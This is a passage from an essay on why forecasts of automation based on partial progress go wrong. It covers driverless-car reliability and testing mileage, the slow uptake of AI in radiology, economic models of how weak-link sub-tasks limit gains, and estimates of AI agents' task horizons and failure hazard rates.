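Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, made a similar inference in private. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a friend at Waymo had taken him for a ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. He now says that demonstrations leave him "extremely unimpressed".

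The races and rides left out a very large number of rare situations. *The AI Progress Paradox* lists black ice, fire hoses, faded lane markings and police directing traffic, among others. Some problems were hard to imagine in advance. People in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete.

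Testing reveals rare situations slowly. If there are 1,000 kinds of strange event and a car meets each kind once in a million miles on average, it meets a strange event about every 1,000 miles. After 100,000 miles of testing, engineers will have seen only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. Many long drives will also have passed without a strange event, so the car can do well in demonstrations.

### The march of nines

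Karpathy's explanation for the delay is what he calls a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. In his experience, each further nine takes about the same amount of work. As a formula, if F is the failure rate and c is the work that one nine takes:

number of nines = log₁₀(1/F)

total work = c × number of nines

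The rule shows how misleading a percentage can be. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, reports that American drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. That is one crash every 526,000 miles, or 5.7 nines per mile. The table shows how far along a developer aiming to match this rate would be at various stages.

| Average distance between failures | Miles without a failure | Nines | Share of the work done |
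|---|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 90% | 1 | 17% |
| 1,000 miles | 99.9% | 3 | 52% |
| 100,000 miles | 99.999% | 5 | 87% |
| 526,000 miles | 99.9998% | 5.7 | 100% |

If a car drives 999 miles out of 1,000 without a failure, its developers have done only about half the work by this rule, though the car sounds nearly finished. If the target is instead to match the rate of crash deaths, about one per 92 million miles, they need eight nines and have done 38% of the work.

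Karpathy's rule fits Bar-Hillel's warning about the last few problems, because 80% reliability is only 0.7 of a nine, and reaching five nines takes about six times the work already done. But Bar-Hillel thought no amount of effort would solve the last few per cent of the problem, while the rule implies that developers can reach any level of reliability short of perfection with enough work.

The evidence for the rule is thin. It is Karpathy's summary of his own experience as an engineer, and he wasn't sure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three during his five years there. The rule also describes how much work each nine takes, so it gives a date only if the amount of work done per year stays the same. A company that doubles its staff or invents a better training method may reach the next nine in half the time.

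The number of nines of reliability a system needs depends on how serious a failure is. Karpathy thinks the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failures are serious, as in driving. Many mistakes are acceptable in casual programming, but he puts software that protects people's personal data in the same category as driving. A forecaster therefore has to state the required reliability as part of the target. Otherwise a system that succeeds nine times out of ten may seem to have reached the target when most of the work remains.

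### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Even when a car has reached the necessary reliability, its developers may be unable to show it. Kalra and Paddock worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were as safe as human drivers. They start with a perfect record. If R is the probability that a car gets through one mile without a failure, the probability that it gets through n miles is Rⁿ. The confidence C that n failure-free miles provide is

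C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Real driverless cars will have some failures, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far they must be driven to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and to detect that they are 20% safer than human drivers. The distances are shorter for injuries and crashes because these are more common than deaths.

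| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, given a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% safer than people | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths, but that was far too little driving to show whether they were more or less deadly than human drivers. A short demonstration is even weaker evidence. According to the formula, a perfect ten-mile ride shows, with 95% confidence, only that the car fails less than about once every four miles. Karpathy's ride in 2014 could therefore have been in a car that was almost ready or in one that was far too unreliable to use.

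The calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same throughout. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to an engineers' mailing list, quotes Lorenzo Strigini making this point. But companies update the software and expand into new cities, so a mile that an old version drove in Phoenix is weaker evidence about a new version in Denver.

Waymo's growth has since made part of the conclusion out of date. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any that existed. According to the Spanish newspaper El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million every quarter. That is nearly the 275 million miles in the first row of the table, but that row assumes no deaths, and a single death raises the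 distance to about 435 million miles. At its current pace, Waymo would need more than fifty years to cover the 11 billion miles in the bottom row, though a safety advantage larger than 20% would take much less driving to detect.

### What had arrived by late 2026

By 2023, Cruise and Waymo were both carrying passengers in San Francisco in cars without drivers. On 2 October that year, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the car had not detected that she was underneath it. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

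Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 across 15 markets in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each city, which total roughly 3,600 cars. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo accounts for about one mile in 15,000.

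Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, made its own comparison using crashes from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) puts the reduction at 81% for injury crashes and 68% for all crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The 68% figure depends partly on IIHS researchers' judgement of which crashes met that standard.

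The IIHS results also vary considerably between cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above the human rate, though the sample there was small. A safety record in one city therefore may not predict the record in another.

Rare situations also remain a problem, even those long known to be difficult, such as construction zones. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars entered a construction zone and, a day later, another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended paid freeway trips in every market where it had offered them, and that similar incidents had occurred in May.

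How late self-driving cars are depends on the target. If the target is a service that ordinary people in one city can use, Waymo reached it in Phoenix in 2020, thirteen years after the last DARPA race and three years after Brin's deadline. Nobody has built a car that can drive anywhere in any conditions. Karpathy's target is closer to this second one, a world in which people no longer need driving licences, so he disputes that self-driving took a decade, since he thinks it hasn't happened yet.

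### Radiology and the single finding

Radiologists interpret X-rays and other medical images. Their work looked unusually easy to automate, because the images are digital and researchers can score a diagnosis as right or wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". In Knowable Magazine's summary, his forecast was that computers would replace radiologists within five years. According to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025), the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel said in 2017 that radiologists would soon be out of work.

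The test results seemed to support them. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, which detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, first published in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025, Deena Mousa explains why this success and hundreds of later ones did not lead to radiologists being replaced.

One reason is that each score covers only a small part of the job. Most models look for a single finding in a single type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a modest part of a day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans in American hospitals. Developers have built few models for rarer scans because they lack enough labelled examples.

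A model's accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from another hospital, where staff may use different equipment or record data differently. Of the models in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. The training images add to the problem because developers tend to leave out blurred pictures and uncertain diagnoses, the cases on which doctors most need help. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

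Even a model that works well on the images may not help the doctor who uses it. Hospitals learned this from earlier software for mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. In trials, doctors with the software did better than doctors without it. Researchers then examined 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 American clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors performed 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer.

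A 2004 trial suggests why. Twenty specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a different group who read the same films without prompts found 68%. The difference was largest when the software had missed the cancer, and many doctors seem to have been reassured when no prompt appeared. That software was primitive by current standards, but doctors may still defer to newer systems. In a more recent study described in Knowable Magazine, even experienced radiologists became much less accurate when an AI system gave them a wrong prediction.

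### The rest of the radiologist's job

Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and patients, teaching, and checking which scans colleagues had ordered. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images, so the current figure may be higher.

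If the 36% figure is right, a department whose AI system read every image would still need 64% of its staff to handle the same number of patients. If doctors then ordered 56% more scans, the department would need its full staff again. An increase of that size is plausible. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Canadian hospital became 98% more productive at reading CT scans within a year. Yet no radiologists lost their jobs, and imaging use among insured Americans rose 60% between 2000 and 2008.

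Radiology has kept growing since Hinton gave his advice in 2016. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, 48% higher than in 2015. Knowable Magazine reports a projection that the number of radiologists will rise by at least 26% over the next three decades.

Radiologists use AI less than one might expect from the number of products. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. A 2024 investigation estimated that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* still puts the figure at about half in 2026. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun trying or using AI in radiology reported a high degree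 of success.

Hinton was partly right about what AI would be able to do. According to Knowable Magazine, AI now matches or exceeds doctors at interpreting some images. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gives a hypothetical example of why hospitals might still keep radiologists. In it, an AI system finds 95% of the nodules on lung scans and radiologists find 90%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would miss only 0.5%, compared with 5% for the AI system alone. The real benefit would be smaller, because some nodules are hard for both to find and because doctors defer to the machine, but radiologists could still catch some nodules that a more accurate AI system misses.

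### Missing ability, permission and cost

Rules can delay the use of a machine that already has the needed ability. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", and hospital managers who agree with him blame the rules for the delay. AuntMinnie replies that AI is not ready to replace radiologists on any meaningful scale. The disagreement matters to a forecaster because a legislature can change a rule in a few months, but nobody knows how long a missing ability will take to develop.

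Machine translation is the simplest case, because almost all of the delay came from the programs' inability to translate well. Customers in the 1960s stayed away because the translations were poor and correcting them was expensive. Nobody needed a licence to use a translation program, and few users risked a lawsuit.

Regulators have mostly responded to how driverless cars performed. California suspended Cruise after a car dragged a pedestrian, and barred Waymo from freeways after its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. Both decisions stopped the cars from operating, but calling the result a regulatory delay would leave out the failures that caused it.

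Cost is a more independent obstacle for self-driving cars. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed over 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but that its cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their miles. Karpathy thinks the service is uneconomical. He also suspects that more people supervise the cars remotely than passengers realise, in which case Waymo has moved part of the driver's job elsewhere instead of eliminating it. He told Patel that he has no inside knowledge of Waymo, so his suspicion deserves limited weight.

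Radiology is the hardest case to interpret, because regulations and insurers' rules would delay even a fully capable system. The FDA is much more lenient with software that assists a doctor than with software that works alone, which must be able to recognise and refuse unsuitable images. Developers also need new approval whenever they retrain a model, so hospitals often use older versions. Many malpractice insurers will not cover a diagnosis unless a doctor has reviewed it.

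But they aren't a complete barrier. The FDA has allowed IDx-DR, a program that screens diabetic patients for eye disease, to work without a doctor. It can be used only for adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and it rejects poor photographs. Its manufacturer accepts liability for errors if clinics follow the instructions. The FDA has therefore allowed a narrow task under favourable conditions, which is roughly what the evidence on ability supports.

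Mammography software provides something close to an experiment, because the obstacles of approval and payment were gone well before the software could improve cancer detection. The FDA approved it in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, paid an extra $7 per screening for its use. By 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of American mammograms, but large studies found no gain in cancer detection, and Medicare withdrew the extra payment in 2018.

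Current models are far better, so the same result might not recur. Katz's claim is also narrower than Hinton's, since AI could take over the first reading of screening mammograms without replacing radiologists in general. Hospitals could test Katz's claim by letting AI read these mammograms alone under a research exemption and counting the cancers it misses. Until someone does that at scale, forecasters would do better to give separate dates for capability and adoption in radiology.

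### Why these cases give no failure rate

Writers remember and retell these cases because the forecasts failed, so the cases can't support the conclusion that forecasts based on partial progress usually fail. A forecast that comes true on time makes a dull story, and few people look it up afterwards.

Three famous cases are compatible with almost any failure rate, because writers may retell failed forecasts much more often than successful ones. If 20 of 100 forecasts failed, and writers retell half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, readers will hear about ten failures and four successes. They will conclude that 71% of such forecasts fail, when the true figure is 20%.

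Mousa briefly mentions that machines make 94% of content moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Removing harmful posts was once a job for people. Cases like this, where software took over most of the decisions, tend to be overlooked, and nobody cites this one as often as radiology in arguments about the pace of AI.

The verdict on a case can also depend on when it is made. In 2019 a historian could have described self-driving cars as a failure with no end in sight, but in late 2026 they were providing half a million paid rides a week. Machine translation looked hopeless in 1966 and is now routine. Hinton's radiology forecast has failed as he stated it, but nobody yet knows whether it was off by ten years or fifty.

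To estimate how often such forecasts fail, researchers need a list that was compiled before the outcomes were known, records each forecast's target and date, and includes the forecasts that came true.

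## Models of how sub-tasks combine into a whole

An AI system that reads scans well can do part of a radiologist's job. How much closer this brings automation of the whole job depends on how the sub-tasks combine. Forecasters often average scores over a list of sub-tasks without noticing that this assumes a particular rule of combination. Other rules give very different answers from the same scores.

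### Three ways to combine ten scores

Suppose a job has ten equally important sub-tasks, and an AI system scores 100% on nine of them and 10% on the last. If y₁ to yₙ are the scores, three common rules for the whole job are:

average = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

product = y₁ × y₂ × … × yₙ

CES = (w₁y₁^ρ + w₂y₂^ρ + … + wₙyₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

CES, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", is a standard formula in economics. The weights w add up to 1, and the elasticity σ measures how readily more of one thing makes up for less of another. When σ is very large, CES gives the same result as the average. When σ is below 1, a sub-task with a poor score is a weak link that drags down the whole. At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to 1 / (w₁/y₁ + … + wₙ/yₙ).

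Suppose the forecaster's threshold is a score of 90% for the whole job, and the weak sub-task improves by ten percentage points a year.

| Rule | Whole job now | Weak sub-task must reach | Years to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 91% | Already high enough | 0 |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 53% | 47% | 3.7 |
| CES, σ = 0.3 | 26% | 57% | 4.7 |
| Product | 10% | 90% | 8 |

The right rule for combining sub-task scores depends on the work. If the ten sub-tasks are ten kinds of customer enquiry that arrive equally often, the average is correct, because the system deals with 91% of customers. If they are ten steps in preparing a drug for injection, the product of the scores is correct, because a mistake at any step spoils the dose. CES suits cases in between, where a low score on one sub-task limits the result but higher scores on the others help a little.

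The product rule also assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated. A system that scores 80% on each of ten steps completes 11% of jobs if this is true, but 80% if it fails on the same difficult fifth of jobs at every step. The separate scores are the same in both cases, so finding out which one applies requires testing the system on whole jobs.

### O-ring jobs

The economist Michael Kremer built the product rule into a theory of production in 1993. He named the theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies it to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, some of which a machine can take over.

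Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the simplest version. The worker has h hours for n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. A machine then does k of the tasks at quality θ, and the worker spreads the same hours over the rest:

output before = (ah/n)ⁿ

output after = θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If a worker has ten hours for ten tasks and does each at quality 1, output is also 1. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the worker has 1.11 hours for each of the other nine, and output rises to 1.11⁹, or about 2.6. Output would stay at 1 if the machine were only 39% as good as the worker. Imas calls this the focus effect.

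Economists often measure a job's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks that AI can do. The job in the example would count as 10% exposed, which many readers would take to mean that one job in ten will be lost. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such measures, which add up task-level risks linearly, overstate how many workers machines will displace when tasks depend on one another. They recommend looking at which tasks are bottlenecks and how automation changes the time workers give to them.

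The size of the gain in the example depends on the strong assumption that quality rises in proportion to time without limit. A proofreader who spends twice as long on a page doesn't find twice as many errors, and can't find more errors than the page contains. The focus effect is real but probably much smaller in most jobs.

The focus effect also ends when the machine takes over the last task. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* starts from this remark. A reader of Imas's article concluded that workers in O-ring jobs would become more and more valuable until they suddenly were not needed. Similarly, in Gans and Goldfarb's model, firms may have to automate several tasks together or none, even when the machines improve smoothly. Steady employment in an occupation is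 therefore weak evidence that its automation is far off.

### The tenfold ceiling

CES with weak links puts a ceiling on what partial automation can achieve. Suppose that AI makes 90% of the tasks in an economy g times as productive and leaves the other 10% exactly as they were. With σ = 0.5,

output = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/g)

Output rises 5.3-fold if g is 10, 9.2-fold if g is 100, and at most tenfold however large g becomes. The tenth improvement of the same kind therefore adds much less than the first, although scores on the automated tasks may improve every year.

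Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. If a share p of a program's running time can be made g times faster, the whole program speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/g)

If a program takes ten hours and new hardware eliminates nine of them, it still takes one hour. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, applies directly to a research project whose steps must be done in sequence. If coding takes a third of the project's time and AI does it all instantly, the project finishes 1.5 times as fast.

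### Weak links in the whole economy

The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use CES to ask how quickly AI could raise economic growth. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with σ = 0.5 unlimited software would raise output by about 2%. Mental work that people could do remotely may account for a third of the economy. Unlimited productivity in that work would multiply output by less than 1.2 at σ = 0.3, by 1.5 at σ = 0.5, and by 3.4 at σ = 0.75. The gain depends far more on σ than on how good the AI systems are.

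Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity between tasks, at 0.3. They cite a review of many studies that found an elasticity of about 0.3 between labour and capital (machines, buildings and software), and argue that the elasticity between tasks can be no higher. They also note that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. This is what one would expect if plentiful computing is of limited use without other things that remain scarce. But other studies they cite put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.4 to 0.7, and at σ = 0.7 the gain from unlimited mental work would be nearly 160%.

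To measure which tasks machines had taken over and when, they had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated in successive decades. They call this measurement "heroic". By their estimate, machines' productivity at automated tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at the tasks they still do. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their later productivity growth, even if existing machines had kept improving.

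They then simulated a future in which automation and the discovery of new ideas speed each other up. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had never accelerated. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and incomes become infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

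In the simulation that continues the historical pattern, Jones and Tonetti compared a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people always do 3% of them. Growth eventually explodes in the first and falls to 0.5% a year in the second, but the two are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If the model is right, a forecaster could not use decades of data on economic growth to infer whether machines will ever take over the last few tasks.

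The version dated 29 March 2026 is marked preliminary, and its estimates depend heavily on Deep Research's judgements. If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, machines' lead over people in business as a whole would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), gave a minimum of five points for a slightly different comparison. These figures affect the dates but not the argument that a weak link limits output.

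Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), replying to Jones in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, accepts weak links but expects automation to remove them sooner than Jones does, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. They disagree about how general AI systems will become, and estimates of σ from past data cannot settle that.

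### The last 1%

Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could dramatically accelerate science this century, but he considers weak links the weakest point in his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he suggests that if AI could automate only 99% of the work that scientific progress requires, the remaining 1% could hold everything up. For example, AI systems might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or be able to run them but unable to get permission from regulators.

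Under the CES formula, unlimited productivity at 99% of tasks raises output a hundredfold if σ is 0.5 but only about sevenfold if σ is 0.3. Both increases would be extraordinary but finite, whereas full automation might bring unlimited growth. Reaching 99% could therefore be enough for "dramatically faster science" but not for "science without human limits".

Karnofsky concedes that his predictions require extreme automation, but replies that it need not cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI systems to develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. With fewer tasks on the list, machines are more likely to master all of them. But a robot factory also has weak links, and he admits he hasn't worked out how AI would do each activity. Jones, writing alone in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), agrees that faster growth requires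 machines to take over the vast majority of weak links.

Karnofsky's worry also applies to surveys of AI researchers. Respondents who are asked when machines will outperform people at "every task" may picture machines that do so at almost every task, and so give a date for a much easier target.

### Long tasks as chains of short ones

The same reasoning applies within a single task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute means the amount of work a person would do in one. This chance is the hazard rate. If T₅₀ is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is

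S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord compares T₅₀ to the half-life of a radioactive atom. An atom that has survived for an hour is no more likely to decay than it was at the start.

Solving the formula for t gives the time horizon at any success rate p:

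Tₚ = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The last column below applies it to an agent with a 50% horizon of twelve hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 1 minute |

A forecaster should therefore expect near-perfect work to come later. If horizons double every seven months, as they had when Ord wrote, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon reaches it about four years after. If horizons double faster, these delays shrink in proportion.

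The hazard would be constant if a long task consisted of many equally difficult steps, all necessary, and agents rarely recovered from mistakes. This is the same product rule, with time in place of the number of sub-tasks.

### Whether the chance of failure stays constant

Ord found that his curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's more complicated one, but he compared the fits only by eye. His curve predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon, while METR's estimate was 0.25. People's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard rate implies.

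In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve with one extra number, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and the estimate for every AI model was significantly below 1. For the agent in the table, a k of 0.6 would cut the 99% horizon from ten minutes to under 40 seconds, but would make the agent better at tasks longer than twelve hours than it would be under a constant hazard. METR's own curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task these agents can do with 99% reliability.

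The estimate of k could also result from mixing tasks of different difficulty, as Ord had mentioned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within every task. The agent succeeds at 72% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks shared a single constant hazard, that rate would imply success at under 4% of ten-hour tasks. The actual rate is 25%, almost entirely because the agent still completes half the easy ones. A plot of success against task length would therefore make the hazard appear to fall.

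Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind METR and Hamilton fitted can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information, because if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, an agent that has succeeded once will usually succeed again. Zhao uses the share of double successes to estimate k separately. In METR's data, none of the main analyses showed a clearly falling hazard, and the estimates for the five leading models in the older dataset suggested a rising one.

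That second finding is tentative. It assumes that repeated attempts are independent, which can't be confirmed from the data, and in the newer dataset it disappears when Zhao keeps only the tasks that people were timed on. Difficulty might also grow faster than human time does, which would produce the same pattern. Zhao, the paper's only author, reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code. The paper's negative result is more secure, and it means forecasters should treat the 99% horizon as uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

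### Estimating problems that nobody has seen

All these formulas need a list of sub-tasks or a record of failures, and the list may be incomplete. Statisticians have a partial remedy. Alan Turing worked out a rule while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If n is the number of failures on record and f₁ is the number whose kind has occurred exactly once,

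chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

If 40 of 100 recorded failures are of kinds seen only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 40%. A failure picked at random from the record has a 40% chance of being the only one of its kind, and so of being new to someone who had seen only the other 99. The next failure should have about the same chance of being new.

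The driverless car in the earlier example could meet 1,000 kinds of strange event. After 100,000 miles it has met about 100 strange events, about 90 of which were of kinds it has met only once. The Good–Turing rule therefore gives a 90% chance that the next strange event will be of a new kind. The true figure is also about 90%, because the car has met only 95 of the 1,000 kinds, but the engineers can get the estimate without knowing how many kinds there are.

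The rule also limits what fixing known problems can achieve. If engineers fix every kind of failure in the record of 100 and cause no new ones, about 40% of failures will remain. A system that worked 99% of the time will then work 99.6% of the time, a gain of only 0.4 of a nine.

Marcel Böhme's *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018) applies this idea to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme treats each kind of program behaviour as a species. If most behaviours have turned up many times, more testing of the same sort is unlikely to reveal many new ones.

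The rule fails when future failures don't come from the same source as past ones, as when a car company moves to a snowier city. Fuzzing tools often make new inputs by altering earlier ones that did something interesting, so the inputs aren't an independent sample. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers sort failures, and it is always 100% if they treat every failure as unique.

The Good–Turing rule's most serious limitation for long-range forecasts is that it estimates how many surprises remain at the present stage, but not how many will arise at the next. Some problems, like the fire crew in Newman's example, can't occur until a system has solved earlier ones, so they don't appear in the record of failures.

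### Getting round a weak link

The tenfold ceiling assumes that the remaining 10% of tasks get no extra workers. But if machines take over 90% of the work, the people who used to do it can move to the remaining tasks, which is the CES counterpart of the focus effect. If they all move and are as good at those tasks as the people already there, each remaining task has ten times as many workers and ten times the output, so the economy's output rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

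Money moves towards weak links too. Imas points out that a firm gains little by automating one of a worker's 20 tasks, since it must still employ someone for the other 19. If only one task is left, automating it saves the whole salary. The last task therefore attracts more investment than its share of the work suggests, and a forecaster who extrapolates from its past rate of progress may predict too late a date for its automation. Extra people and money help less when the delay is a fixed wait, such as a clinical trial that must follow its patients for five years.

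*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that firms can group into chains, which AI runs from beginning to end. A firm may give AI a step that people do better if the steps before and after it are already automated, because passing the work to a person and back costs more than the loss in quality. In another draft, Demirer and colleagues add that one improvement in AI can affect many points along the chain. Comparing AI with people one step at a time would miss both effects.

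Adding a check after each step is a simple redesign that changes the result of the product rule. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time finishes the whole task 12% of the time. If a test after each step catches 80% of mistakes and the agent gets one more try, each step succeeds 97% of the time and the whole task 57% of the time, even though the agent is no better on each attempt. This works only where mistakes are easy to detect, which is more common in programming than in choosing a research question.

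A general advance, such as a better training method, may improve performance on all the sub-tasks at once. The table shows a job with ten necessary steps, assuming the system is equally good at each.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole job |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

While the success rate on each step rises from 50% to 80%, an observer who looks only at finished jobs sees almost no progress. A further rise to 95% takes the system from failing at most jobs to completing most of them. People usually cite the product rule to warn against optimism, but here it would lead that observer to think the target was further off than it was.

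Some evidence suggests that abilities improve together. Desai and colleagues found correlations between benchmarks, and Ord notes that METR's 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same rate, which would happen if each new model were less likely to fail at every point in a task. Both findings concern tasks that AI developers can test cheaply on a computer, so they may not apply to every step of a job. If nine steps succeed 99% of the time and the tenth succeeds only 10% of the time, the system completes about 9% of the jobs.

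## Estimates of the fraction of the distance covered

Researchers may be able to estimate how far their field has come even if they cannot list everything that remains to be solved. In 2012, Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, based a forecast on such an estimate. In *AI Progress Estimate*, written after a conference on probability methods in AI, he guessed that the field had come 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, without noticeable acceleration. Others at the conference who had been in the field that long roughly agreed.

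If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in t years and keeps the same average pace, the whole distance takes t/f years. Subtracting the t years already spent gives

remaining time = t/f − t = t(1 − f)/f

| Fraction covered in 20 years | Years remaining |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3,980 |
| 1% | 1,980 |
| 5% | 380 |
| 10% | 180 |
| 20% | 80 |
| 50% | 20 |

The result is very sensitive to f when f is small. Few people could say with confidence whether their field has come 5% of the way or 10%, but the two resulting estimates differ by 200 years. Hanson concluded only that there was probably at least a century to go, and "maybe a great many centuries".

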